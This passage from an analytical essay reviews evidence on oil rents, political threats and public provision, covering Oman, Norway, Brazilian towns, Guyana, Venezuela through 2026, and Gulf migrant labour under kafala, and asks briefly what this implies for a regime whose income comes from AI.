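The test is whether health and education improved more than expected after a serious movement appeared, and whether this depended on oil and on what the movement wanted.

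1. **Finding the movements.** The Varieties of Democracy project asks experts to rate the activity of "anti-system movements" in each country and year from 0 to 4. Such a movement must have a mass base, aim to change the political system fundamentally and operate outside normal electoral competition. Eibl and Hertog count a country as threatened from the first year it scores at least 3, which means a substantial threat to the regime. It stays in that group afterwards.
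2. **Separating them by aim.** Leftist, rightist and religious movements count as center-seeking. Movements for secession or autonomy count as separatist.
3. **Separating countries by oil.** A country is oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rent and began production before 2000. A movement counts if it appeared no more than five years before the rent first exceeded $100 per person, since earlier ones are unlikely to have affected how rulers used the money.
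4. **Estimating what would have happened otherwise.** Eibl and Hertog use a generalised form of synthetic control. From countries without a movement, it estimates the trends that many countries share. It then uses at least ten years of data from before the movement to estimate how closely each threatened country followed those trends.
5. **Measuring the gap.** The difference between the actual and the expected outcome, averaged across countries over the 15 years after the movement appeared, is the estimated effect.

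The model behind the fourth step can be written in words:

*outcome = effect of the movement + effect of measured conditions + (shared trends × the country's response to them) + error*

Suppose secondary enrolment in the comparison countries rises by 20 points, and enrolment in the threatened country used to rise half as much as theirs. Its expected gain is then 10 points. If its enrolment actually rises by 25 points, the method attributes the extra 15 to the movement.

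The measured conditions include GDP per person, although Eibl and Hertog criticise other studies for controlling for it. Their main findings largely held when they ran the model without any of these conditions.

### What the test found

Two of the outcomes are enrolment rates. The other two are expert ratings of how equally people can get basic health care and education, on a scale from 0 (at least three quarters of people lack access to good services) to 4 (fewer than 5 percent lack it). The number of threatened countries behind each estimate is in brackets.

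| Estimated effect | Center-seeking, oil-rich | Center-seeking, oil-poor | Separatist, oil-rich | Separatist, oil-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health equality (0–4) | +0.25 (14) | −0.01 (16) | +0.06 (5) | +0.05 (7) |
| Education equality (0–4) | +0.22 (16) | −0.09 (16) | +0.36 (5) | −0.12 (7) |
| Primary enrolment, points | +9.7 (7) | −5.9 (8) | −8.9 (3) | +11.5 (4) |
| Secondary enrolment, points | +15.0 (9) | −0.5 (13) | +0.4 (4) | −5.5 (6) |

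The first column is the only one in which every estimate is positive, and all four are statistically significant. Secondary enrolment rose by 15 points more than expected in oil-rich states that faced a center-seeking movement and hardly changed in oil-poor ones. This pattern would be expected if the threat gives rulers a reason to spend on schooling and oil gives them the money. The gains in health and education equality are smaller, about a quarter of one step on the scale.

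The other results are mixed. In oil-rich states, separatist movements were associated with a larger gain in education equality than center-seeking movements were, but also with a fall in primary enrolment. Eibl and Hertog put little trust in the primary enrolment results, which come from the fewest countries and are hard to compare because many countries soon reach full enrolment.

### How much weight the result can bear

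The estimate for secondary enrolment has a standard error of only 1.7 points, even though it comes from just nine countries. The estimate that separatist movements raised primary enrolment by 11.5 points in oil-poor states has almost the same standard error and comes from four countries. Eibl and Hertog have good reasons to doubt that second estimate. Since their method gave a small standard error to an estimate they doubt, it probably understates the uncertainty in the first estimate too.

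Their second method supports the general pattern but gives different sizes. It compares changes in threatened countries with changes in unthreatened ones over the same years, and lets the effect vary with the amount of oil rent. For center-seeking movements, the estimated effect on secondary enrolment is:

*−2.97 + 1.22 × ln(oil rent per person)*

The same calculation for separatist movements has −6.04 and 1.66 in place of those numbers. The results in percentage points are:

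| Oil rent per person | Center-seeking movement | Separatist movement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| $8,000 | +8.0 | +8.8 |

At Oman's level of rent, a center-seeking movement raises enrolment by 8 points, about half the headline figure. Separatist movements raise it just as much, which the theory does not predict and which Eibl and Hertog mention as a possible exception. The two kinds of movement differ much more clearly in the health ratings, which at $8,000 rise by about 0.8 with a center-seeking movement and almost not at all with a separatist one. The evidence that a serious threat improves provision in oil-rich states is therefore stronger than the evidence that only a center-seeking threat does.

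The results broadly hold without the Middle East and without regimes that depended on foreign support, so Oman's British advisers and Gulf politics are less likely to be the whole explanation. They do not hold for the few center-seeking movements that were religious or right-wing. Leftists usually demand redistribution, so a ruler can answer them with schools and clinics. A movement that wants religious law or a different ruling family might not accept either. A threat of revolt may therefore not always push rulers in the same direction.

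The results also do not hold for income from minerals other than oil or from foreign aid, so the finding is so far limited to oil. Eibl and Hertog note that income from the other sources is much smaller, which may be the reason.

Poor provision may also be what leads people to rebel, as it was in Dhofar, and a country with very few schools has more room to improve than one with many. Eibl and Hertog answer that threatened and unthreatened countries followed similar trends before the movements appeared, and that they found no effect when they moved the supposed start of each threat back two years. These checks help, but they cannot rule out the effect of another change that happened at the same time as the movement, such as the change of ruler in Oman.

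Another difficulty is that a country is coded as threatened once a movement appears, whoever governs it later. If revolutionaries win and build schools, those schools count towards the effect of the threat, even though no ruler built them out of fear of revolt. The test therefore measures what happened in countries after a serious movement appeared, which is a little different from how incumbents respond to one.

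Eibl and Hertog also did not test the half of the theory that Equatorial Guinea illustrates, which is that unthreatened rulers with oil provide less than rulers without it, and they say their design cannot show this. Jack Paine argued in 2016 that oil wealth prevents civil wars over control of the central government. If he is right, oil gives rulers the money to be generous but makes the threat that prompts generosity less common, and Oman would be a poor guide to the typical case.

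Eibl and Hertog's article appeared in print only in 2024, and no other team seems to have published a reanalysis yet. Their data are public, so others could check how much the results depend on a few countries. For now, a forecaster can reasonably use the study for the direction of the effect, but not for the 15-point estimate of its size.

### Welfare together with repression

Oil-rich rulers have generally paid for both welfare and a security force, whereas the ruler in the toy model chose between them. Eibl and Hertog find that physical repression increased after movements of every kind, in both rich and poor countries. Qaboos still gave 45 percent of his much larger budget to defence and security in 1975, and a large, efficient army helped him defeat the rebels his schools had begun to win over. British diplomats had reported as early as 1970 that civilian government was drawing Dhofaris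 back to the sultan and splitting the rebellion.

Omanis gained health care and schooling from the revolt, but no power over the government. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to prefer this to political reform because it leaves rulers in control of policy. They also find no general improvement in state capacity after movements like this one, so the government can provide services but is not especially good at regulating or taxing.

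Rulers seem to have paid for both soldiers and welfare because neither was reliable alone. Soldiers could defect or lose, as those of Oman's Sultan Said seemed about to do in 1970, and welfare took years to win people over. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect rulers to keep providing welfare if AI gives them a force that cannot defect or lose.

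## Institutions older than the oil: Norway and Venezuela

Norwegian governments have spent the country's oil money on the whole population, though none has had to buy off a revolutionary movement. The usual explanation is that Norway had a well-established democracy and a capable civil service before anyone found oil there in 1969. Venezuela also had elected governments while it lived on oil, from 1958, but its people eventually lost both the money and the vote. Unlike Norway, Venezuela had exported oil for decades under dictators before it became a democracy.

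### How Norway handles oil income

Norway claimed the seabed off its coast in 1963, six years before the American company Phillips found the first large oil field there. It already had experience of taking a share of a natural resource, because laws from the early twentieth century required many private owners of waterfalls to hand their power stations to the state when their licences expired. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, now called Equinor, in which the state still owns two-thirds of the shares.

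Oil companies in Norway pay 78 percent tax on their profits from production, while other businesses pay 22 percent. On a barrel that costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the tax takes about $47 of the $60 rent. The state also owns direct stakes in many fields and collects its share of the profits.

The government's net income from oil and gas goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament established in 1990. The fund invests only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a failing company in their own constituency. It was worth about 21 trillion kroner, or roughly $2 trillion, at the end of 2025. Money leaves the fund only when parliament votes to cover a gap in the annual budget:

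*transfer from the fund = government spending − revenue from everything except oil and gas*

Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that this transfer should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. They assumed a return of 4 percent until 2017 and have assumed 3 percent since. Three percent of 21 trillion kroner is 630 billion, or around $11,000 for each resident. That is more than Oman or Equatorial Guinea received in rent per person. The transfer now pays for about a quarter of government spending.

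The guideline also limits how much a boom can add to government spending. When gas prices soared in 2022, oil and gas brought the government nearly 1.3 trillion kroner. Saving all of it would let the government spend only about 39 billion more each year. A politician therefore has little windfall money to spend on winning the next election.

Norway's parliament could abandon the 3 percent guideline, which is not fixed in law, and it approved larger transfers during the pandemic. A large fund does not guarantee accountability either. Norway's fund is worth roughly 400 percent of GDP and Kuwait's even more, but Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024.

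Norwegians still pay for most of what their government does, partly through a 25 percent value-added tax. Norway is therefore better evidence about whether voters can control a large oil rent than about how a government treats people whose labour it does not need.

The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that Norway's existing institutions helped it settle disputes through routine procedures, correct mistakes and limit the scramble for oil money. She also observed that Norway was already rich enough not to need new revenue urgently. Bhavnani and colleagues, who quote her, point out that Norway is a single case and differed from countries such as Venezuela in many other ways. Norway's experience alone therefore cannot separate the effect of institutions from that of wealth.

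### Producers and grabbers

The Norwegian economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik set out a general version of the argument in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). In their model, entrepreneurs can become either producers or "grabbers", who try to capture resource rent through corruption, political connections or force. Producers also receive some of the rent, but where institutions are weak they receive less than grabbers do.

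Institutional quality, *q*, is a producer's share of the rent divided by a grabber's share. At *q* = 1 grabbing has no advantage, while at *q* = 0 grabbers take everything. Everyone chooses to produce if:

*q ≥ total rent / (total rent + total profit from production)*

Suppose 100 people can each earn 2 from production, and *q* is 0.5. If the rent is 100, a producer earns 2 plus a rent share of 1, for a total of 3. A grabber would get twice the rent share, or 2, so nobody switches to grabbing. If the rent rises to 800, a producer earns 10 but a grabber would get 16. Institutions that prevent grabbing when the rent is small can therefore fail to prevent it when the rent is large.

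Production also becomes less profitable as people leave it, because businesses buy from one another. In the model, a country can settle into grabbing and become poorer because it has more resources.

This helps explain why Norway, which had a productive economy before its oil, was better placed than a poor country with the same institutions would have been. The formula is also discouraging about an AI-funded regime, because if people can earn almost nothing from production, *q* must be close to 1 to stop them competing for the rent instead.

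Mehlum and colleagues tested the model on economic growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They rated institutions from 0 to 1, using measures such as the rule of law and corruption, and estimated the effect of resource exports as a share of GDP on annual growth:

*effect on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality*

On these estimates, a country with an institutional rating of 0.5 and resource exports worth 10 percent of GDP would grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without those exports. The harm disappears when institutions are very good, at a rating of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

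However, the institutional ratings date from the 1980s, late in the period they are supposed to explain, so poor growth or resource wealth may already have damaged the institutions. The resource measure also includes farm products, and the income from economic growth may not be widely shared. The regression supports the argument about institutions but does not establish how an oil government will treat its people.

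### Twelve countries after their discoveries peaked

If earlier institutions protect a country, oil should do less political damage where democracy was already strong. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this in 12 developing countries using synthetic control, with democracy scored on the Polity index from −10 to 10.

Their event is the year in which oil discoveries peaked. They suggest that rulers tighten their hold on power afterwards to secure what is left, unless democratic institutions prevent it. As mentioned earlier, India and Colombia showed no significant change. They were the only two strong democracies among the 12. These are some of their results about 25 years after the peak:

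| | Score before the peak | Resource rent before the peak (% of GDP) | Later score | Estimated later score without the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 9.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Colombia | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Brazil | −8.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Cameroon | −7.5 | 4.1 | −4.0 | 5.1 |
| Republic of the Congo | −7.5 | 39.6 | −4.0 | 3.8 |
| Gabon | −9.0 | 47.6 | −2.3 | −6.5 |

The two democracies are weak evidence about rentier states, because neither depended much on rent. Colombia also finished more than two points below its estimate. That gap counts as insignificant because countries without the event often showed gaps as large. With gaps that large being common, the test could easily have missed some real harm. Masi and Ricciuti dropped Malaysia, the next most democratic country they considered, because they could not find a mix of countries that matched its earlier scores.

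The choice of comparison countries affects the other results too. Bulgaria makes up more than a third of the comparison for Viet Nam. Bulgaria's communist government fell in 1989 and Viet Nam's did not, for reasons that probably had little to do with when oil discoveries peaked. Removing Portugal from the comparison for Brazil makes the estimated effect positive. In Gabon, strikes and demonstrations led to multiparty politics in the 1990s, and its level of democracy ended up higher than the estimate.

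The study is still useful because it shows how much individual cases differ from the average. But it cannot show that good institutions would restrain a government with Kuwait's income, and Masi and Ricciuti leave to later research the question of whether limits on rulers explain their results.

### Mayors with oil money in Brazil

Brazil allows a much better test, because mayors do not control the size of their town's oil windfall. Under a 1997 law, a coastal municipality's share of offshore royalties depends on its population, the oil price and lines that officials draw out to sea from its coastline. The wells are far offshore and their suppliers cluster around one port, so the oil affects most towns only through the town hall's budget.

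Bhavnani and colleagues followed 939 municipalities through four elections between 2000 and 2012. They measured the strength of each municipality's institutions by its local tax revenue as a share of GDP in 2000, before most of the royalties arrived. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased the mayor's chance of re-election by 6.5 percentage points where tax collection was one standard deviation below average, but had no significant effect where it was one standard deviation above. The benefit to mayors was detectable in the roughly 60 percent of municipalities that collected less than about 4 percent of GDP in tax.

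The money seems to have bought support. In towns with weak tax collection, mayors hired more staff and spent more on administration, and turnout rose by 1.5 points. But health and education spending responded no differently there than elsewhere, so better services probably do not explain why these mayors did better. Voters also had as many candidates as before.

Some of these effects are small. In the towns with the weakest tax collection, a 10 percent rise in royalties increased municipal employment per person by only 0.25 percent. Estimates for campaign spending and the concentration of a mayor's votes point in the same direction, but their variation with institutional strength is not statistically significant. A higher re-election rate is also not necessarily bad, since Brazilian voters re-elect fewer than a third of their mayors.

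Because the study measures institutions by tax collection, its main result has two possible explanations. A town that collects a lot of tax may have competent officials who also catch corruption, but it also has taxpayers with a reason to watch the mayor. Bhavnani and colleagues also looked at local councils that let citizens oversee education, policing and planning, and found that royalties helped mayors less in towns with more of these councils. They treat this result cautiously because their council data begin only in 2004 and the royalties may have influenced which towns set councils up.

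In 2013 Brazil's national government required municipalities to spend royalties on education and health. Mayors could not repeal this national rule, but a national government that receives the rent usually writes its own rules for spending it.

### Guyana's sudden wealth

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, is a fragile democracy that now receives a very large oil rent. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and production began at the end of 2019. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) reports that Guyana's GDP per person has already tripled, and that oil supplies over 37 percent of government revenue and 92 percent of exports.

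Guyana was democratic when it found oil, about as much as Botswana was when it found diamonds in 1967, but much less than Norway was in the late 1960s. Most voters support one of two parties, one mainly Indo-Guyanese and the other mainly Afro-Guyanese. Parties win seats in parliament in proportion to their votes, but the presidency goes to the list with the most votes, so a party can win all the executive power without a majority.

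Guyana's worst political crisis began before the oil revenue arrived. In December 2018 the government lost a confidence vote, which should have led to an election within 90 days. It delayed the election until March 2020, and officials then altered the count in the largest district. The president conceded only after five months of pressure from foreign governments and a ruling by the Caribbean Court of Justice.

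Swenson and Schmoll attribute the crisis to winner-take-all politics and to parties with little commitment to democracy. Guyana had rigged elections decades before it had oil, and most of the politicians, officials and experts they interviewed thought the problem would have existed without oil. Their account of the crisis's origins is persuasive, but it is harder to tell whether expected oil wealth made the governing party more reluctant to leave office. Most interviewees accepted that it might have added to the temptation. The study rests on 11 interviews, several of them with people who had worked in Guyana's government or parties.

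They also report that Guyana has not become a rentier state, on the grounds that public employment rose only from 22 to 23 percent of the workforce. But those figures run from late 2017 to early 2021, ending little more than a year after oil began flowing. Oil revenue more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025, so more recent employment figures would be a fairer test.

Guyana's savings fund shows how easily a government can loosen its own rules. A 2019 law restricted withdrawals, partly to avoid a resource curse. The opposition took office in 2020, rewrote the law a year later to permit more spending and gave control of the fund to a board that the government appoints. In 2024 it raised the limits again and announced free university tuition, cheaper electricity and a one-off $1,000 cash grant.

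These benefits reached ordinary people, so looser rules did not lead to neglect. Swenson and Schmoll suggest that too much caution could endanger democracy, because people who see none of the money may turn to a less democratic challenger. In the 2025 election, a new party led by a businessman under US sanctions came second after promising people a larger share. Swenson and Schmoll also quote an older judgment that such funds "may work only when they are not needed", which describes Norway's fund fairly well.

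### Venezuela's democracy before Chávez

Venezuela became a major oil exporter in the 1920s under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, and much of its modern state developed around oil revenue. In 1958 a popular uprising and a military revolt removed a later dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez. The main non-communist parties then agreed to respect election results and share government posts.

Venezuela's arrangement worked well for a long time. The opposition won four presidential elections in a row between 1968 and 1983 and took office peacefully each time, while soldiers ruled much of South America. Oil paid for schools, clinics, subsidies and a growing number of public jobs, and citizens paid little tax. The parties and their allied unions distributed many of these benefits, so loyal members had a better chance of getting a job, a loan or a house.

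Venezuela's oil income fell in the 1980s, and the government had heavy debts. In February 1989 President Carlos Andrés Pérez, who had led the country during the 1970s boom, raised fuel prices and bus fares. Riots broke out, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992 and was elected president in 1998.

Scholars disagree about oil's part in this decline. Karl argued that oil had produced a state that could distribute money but not raise it, and parties that could not adapt when the money ran short. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil had helped the democracy survive, because governments could spend on the poor without taxing the rich, who therefore had less reason to support a coup. On his account, falling rent brought back conflict over redistribution.

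In both accounts, the political peace depended on oil money. Andersen and colleagues found that dictatorships tend to open up after oil production falls, while in Venezuela the loss of income weakened a democracy. Both patterns make sense if rent helps whoever is in power. Venezuela is therefore an example of a democracy that had little besides oil money to hold it together, rather than of oil simply destroying democracy.

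### Chávez and the state oil company

The government had nationalised the oil industry in 1976, but professional managers still ran the state company, PDVSA, with considerable independence. Chávez wanted control of its money. In April 2002 he dismissed several of its executives, and later that month a coup removed him from power for two days. PDVSA staff joined a general strike that December. After the strike collapsed, Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, including many of the company's most experienced engineers and managers.

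Opponents then began collecting signatures for a referendum to remove him. In 2003 Chávez launched the "missions", social programmes that sent Cuban doctors into poor neighbourhoods, sold subsidised food and taught adults to read. He later said he had started them after a poll suggested he would lose the referendum. He won it in 2004 with 59 percent of the vote. This sequence resembles the one Eibl and Hertog describe in autocracies, except that the immediate threat was a referendum.

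Much of the money for the missions bypassed the ordinary budget. PDVSA paid for some programmes directly, and from 2005 a fund under the president's control received a share of oil income and central bank reserves. Venezuela had set up a savings fund for oil income in 1998, but the government repeatedly changed the fund's rules and had withdrawn nearly all the money by 2003.

By official figures, the share of households in poverty fell from more than half in 2003 to under 30 percent by 2008. It is hard to tell how much the missions contributed, because the oil price rose several-fold in the same years and the economy was recovering from the strike. Poverty would probably have fallen somewhat under any government.

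The same control allowed the government to punish people. Its supporters published the names of everyone who had signed the petition against Chávez. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues matched the list to household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to other people's after publication, and their chance of having a job fell by 1.3 percentage points. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state gains leverage over people who depend on its support, and Venezuela is one of the few places where the effects of that leverage have been measured.

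Existing institutions slowed Chávez but did not stop him. A new constitution in 1999 strengthened the presidency, and in 2004 his majority in parliament added 12 judges to a supreme court of 20. Oil income made him popular, and he kept winning elections while he did this. A forecaster who checks only whether a country is democratic when the money arrives would miss this way of losing democracy.

### The collapse under Maduro

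Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez in 2013, and the oil price fell by more than half from the middle of 2014. The government had saved little and borrowed heavily during the boom. Oil output fell from over 3 million barrels a day in the late 1990s to an average of about half a million in 2020. The economy shrank by around three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and prices rose more than a thousandfold in 2018. Nearly 8 million people have left the country.

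Few economists dispute that price and exchange controls, underinvestment in PDVSA and the fall in the oil price all damaged Venezuela's economy. They disagree mainly about US sanctions, which restricted the government's borrowing from August 2017 and its oil sales from January 2019. Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs argued in 2019 that sanctions had caused tens of thousands of deaths. They compared Venezuela's oil output with Colombia's, which had followed a similar path until 2017. Critics replied that Colombia was a poor comparison and that living standards had fallen mostly before the sanctions.

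The dates support the critics' view that the crisis began before these sanctions, since the rise in Venezuela's estimated child mortality took place between 2009 and 2016. But oil output fell much faster after August 2017, and selling less oil hurts a country that imports most of its medicine. Sanctions probably made a severe crisis considerably worse, though nobody knows by how much.

Maduro stayed in power despite losing most of the oil rent, which shows that a ruler who can still satisfy the army can survive such a loss. His government distributed cheap food boxes, gave officers control of profitable businesses and jailed opponents. In 2024 the electoral authority declared him re-elected without publishing detailed results, although tallies that the opposition collected from polling stations showed its candidate winning easily.

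### Washington takes control of the income

US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Six days later the US government created a fund to hold Venezuela's export income from oil, gas and minerals, according to Infobae's *Exigen a Delcy Rodríguez precisar cuánto recibió y en qué utilizó* (2026). The money is held in the US Treasury, so a foreign government now controls the access of Venezuela's rulers to their rent.

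By August nobody had published a full account of it. The campaign group Transparencia Venezuela estimated that exports had earned $15.2 billion in 2026, that $12–13 billion had entered the American fund and that $6–8 billion had reached the Venezuelan government. It criticised the secrecy on both sides.

The Venezuelan government released its own figures in November. PSUV's *Pdta Delcy Rodriguez destina el 99% de la inversión de los fondos* (2026), a statement by the ruling party, claims that $99 of every $100 received from oil and mining since January went on public-sector pay and pensions. The statement's own numbers do not support that wording:

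| January to November 2026 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Income | 15,603 |
| Total paid out | 14,860 |
| Pay and pensions | 14,710 |
| Running the government | 150.5 |

Pay and pensions took 99 percent of what Venezuela's government paid out of two oil-fed state funds, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says Pay Takes 99% of Oil Funds* (2026). That was 94 percent of what the funds received, and neither percentage describes the whole budget. Oil and oil products supplied $15.1 billion of the funds' income, according to Kommersant's *Власти Венесуэлы отчитались о направлении 99% нефтедоходов на зарплаты и пенсии* (2026).

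Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that provision is generous. The $14.7 billion comes to a little over $500 for each of roughly 28 million residents. Public-sector pay can go to soldiers and police as well as nurses and teachers. A government can pass on nearly all its rent and still leave people poor if the rent is small, and it can use the same payments to keep its own employees loyal.

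Venezuelans have not yet been able to vote on any of this. In August the government and the opposition began talks under US supervision about a new electoral council, political prisoners and a transition (Lozano 2026, *Bajo tutela de EE.UU., el chavismo y la oposición iniciaron un diálogo*). In September Rodríguez said that elections would come when the country was ready and that she would not set a date (Sánchez 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez*). Washington also considered the country unready and had given priority to an oil deal, according to Rey Maté (2026, *Sin elecciones a la vista*).

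In late October the United States ruled out an early vote, saying it would not be fair (Euronews, *EE.UU. descarta que Venezuela celebre elecciones por el momento*, 2026). It supports a plan for Rodríguez to declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who has returned to the country, is willing to negotiate. On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a reformed electoral authority but again named no date (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026).

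### Who controls the rent

Formal rules about oil money matter less than who can change them and what happens to a government that does. Norway and Guyana have similar rules, since a majority in either parliament could vote to spend more of the fund. But Norwegian governments usually need votes from several parties, which makes it hard for one party to take the money for itself, while in Guyana the winning party can rewrite the law alone.

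| | Who decides how to spend the rent | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliament | Parliament, usually with several parties agreeing |
| Brazilian towns since 2013 | Mayors, within national rules | National government |
| Guyana | Governing party | Governing party |
| Venezuela under Chávez | President | President and his majority |
| Venezuela in 2026 | Acting government, once Washington releases the money | Washington |

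Citizens do not automatically gain control of the money when a ruler loses it. In 2026 Rodríguez has more reason to satisfy Washington than to satisfy Venezuelan voters, because Washington can withhold her government's income and voters cannot yet remove her. An AI-funded regime could be in a similar position if a foreign government or company owned the AI that produced its income. Its citizens would then need influence over that owner as well as their own rulers.

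Norway's voters had that kind of influence before the oil, and they have kept it while still paying most of the state's bills. Nobody has observed whether they would keep it if the fund paid for everything. Each increase in the share of Norway's budget that comes from the fund makes the country a slightly better test of whether voters in an old democracy can control a government that does not need their taxes.

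## Who is entitled to a share: citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf monarchies

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provide generously for their citizens, but most of their residents are migrants, who do nearly all the private-sector work and have no claim on the oil money. Saudi Arabia makes the same distinction, although its citizens are still a majority. Any conclusion about how these governments treat "their people" therefore depends on whether it includes migrants.

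### What citizens receive and who does the work

Gulf citizens get free schooling and health care, and can expect cheap fuel and utilities, help with housing and a good chance of a government job. Qatar supplies its citizens' homes with free electricity and water, and Kuwait pays a supplement to citizens who take private-sector jobs. Migrants can use some public services, often for a fee, but very few become citizens. Someone who has worked in Dubai for thirty years normally has to leave when the job their visa depends on ends.

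Kuwait's accounts give an idea of the gap between what citizens and migrant workers receive. The state spent 19.2 billion dinars on salaries and subsidies in the year to March 2026, including 4.2 billion on subsidies, according to Kuwait News. The remaining 15 billion, spent on salaries, comes to about 10,000 dinars ($32,000) for each citizen, including children, although some of it pays foreign staff. The minimum wage for a domestic worker, which the government set in 2016, is 60 dinars a month, or 720 a year.

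The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) puts Kuwait's population at 4.5 million, of whom about 1.5 million are citizens. The other figures below are approximations from mid-2020s national statistics. The workforce shares are rougher because some counts leave out domestic workers and the Emirates publishes little data.

| | Citizens' share of population | Citizens' share of workforce |
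|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | about 56% | about a quarter |
| Kuwait | about a third | 15–20% |
| Qatar | 10–12% | about 5% |
| Emirates | 10–12% | under 10% |

Saudi Arabia fits the pattern least well. It has far less oil per citizen than its smaller neighbours and can't give everyone a government job, so it has set quotas that push private companies to hire Saudis. More than two million Saudis now work in the private sector. The non-oil economy reached a record 57.7 percent of GDP in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). But that share rises automatically when oil output falls, as it did that year, and foreigners do much of the non-oil work. The record is therefore weak evidence that the kingdom now depends on its citizens' labour.

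### How kafala works

Kafala, the sponsorship system, ties a migrant's legal status to an employer. In its traditional form it works like this:

1. An employer obtains permission to bring in a foreign worker and becomes that worker's sponsor.
2. A recruitment agent in a country such as Nepal or Bangladesh finds the worker, who often borrows money to pay the agent, even where the law requires the employer to pay.
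3. The government issues a residence permit that is valid only while the worker stays with the sponsor.
4. The worker needs the sponsor's consent to change jobs and, in some countries, to go home.
5. If the worker leaves anyway, the sponsor can report an "absconding", after which the police can arrest and deport the worker.

The debt adds to the power the permit gives employers. A worker who owes many months' wages at home would struggle to repay them if deported, so an employer can pay late or ignore the contract with little fear that the worker will quit.

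Several governments have loosened these rules. Qatar ended exit permits for most workers in 2018 and extended the change to domestic workers in 2020. That year it also let workers change jobs without their employer's consent, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals ($275) a month. Since 2021 Saudi Arabia has allowed many private-sector workers to change jobs after a year, but the reform excluded domestic workers. In most of these countries the employer still controls the residence permit and can still report a worker as missing, so a right to leave may be hard to use. Kuwait, by contrast, has tightened its rules, and since July 2025 foreigners in its private sector have needed their employer's permission to travel abroad.

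### Wages, deaths and deportation

Migrants' jobs in the Gulf pay badly by local standards but very well by the standards of most migrants' home countries. The economist Michael Clemens studied Indians who had applied for construction work in the Emirates just before the 2008 financial crisis, when the collapse of building projects determined which of them got to go. Working in the Emirates raised the return to these families' labour about fourfold. Gains like this are why millions of people choose to work under kafala, a system that treats them as temporary. Forecasters can't explain this continuing migration if they describe kafala only as exploitation.

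The sponsorship system holds down migrants' wages. In 2011 the Emirates began letting migrants change employers when their contracts ended, without the old employer's consent. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang compared workers whose contracts expired just before and just after the change, and found that it raised earnings by about 10 percent and that fewer workers went home. Employers had needed these workers just as much before the reform, but the workers had little bargaining power until other employers were free to hire them. After the reform, however, companies hired fewer new recruits and paid them less.

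Deaths are much harder to measure. In 2021 *The Guardian* counted more than 6,500 deaths among migrants from five South Asian countries in Qatar over about a decade. The count covers every cause of death and every occupation, so it is not the number who died building World Cup stadiums, as people often claim. It averages about 650 deaths a year in a population of well over a million. That would be a low rate for ordinary adults, but these were mostly young men who had passed a medical examination. The International Labour Organization counted 50 work-related deaths in Qatar in 2020.

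Such counts probably understate deaths from work, because officials often record "natural causes" or "cardiac arrest" without a post-mortem. Bandana Pradhan and colleagues examined the deaths of about 1,350 Nepali workers in Qatar between 2009 and 2017 and found that officials had attributed 571 of them to cardiovascular problems. These cardiovascular deaths were more common in hot months, and the researchers estimated that protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of them.

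Gulf monarchies deport migrant workers on a large scale. Saudi Arabia sent home about 260,000 Ethiopians between May 2017 and March 2019, by the International Organization for Migration's count. Governments also use deportation to punish collective action. When workers in Doha blocked a road in August 2022 over months of unpaid wages, Qatar detained some of them and deported several, though it also said it would pay the missing wages.

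### Needed, but easy to replace

Gulf states need little productive work from their citizens and a great deal from foreigners, yet citizens have by far the stronger claim to a share of the state's wealth. If being needed were enough to protect people, one would expect the opposite.

This seems to be because a country can need workers without needing any particular worker. Kuwait had perhaps 350,000 Palestinian residents before Iraq invaded in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and civil servants who had been there for decades. The Palestinian leadership sided with Iraq. Most of the Palestinians in Kuwait fled during the occupation or left under pressure after it, and Kuwait filled their jobs with other foreigners. In the same crisis, Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges that had let Yemenis work without a sponsor, and some 800,000 went home. Both governments gave up a large and useful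 workforce for political reasons, and neither economy collapsed.

Migrants earn a wage because their labour is needed, but that need has not brought them a share of the rent, a vote or a right to stay. The wage is worth a lot to them, though it lasts only as long as the job.

Gulf rulers still need their citizens, who staff the ministries and much of the armed forces, and they have expanded welfare when they feared revolt, as in Oman. The Gulf therefore can't show how rulers would treat citizens they didn't need at all. But it is evidence against the narrower claim that governments provide for people only when they can recover the cost from those people's work. If machines took over the migrants' jobs, the migrants would lose the one thing their work had secured, while citizens' incomes would depend on whether the ruler still counted them as citizens.

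### Kuwait's Bidoon

Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 recognised families who had settled there before 1920 as original citizens. Many people, especially nomads, failed to register or could not prove that they qualified. They and their descendants are known as the Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without nationality", and number around 100,000.

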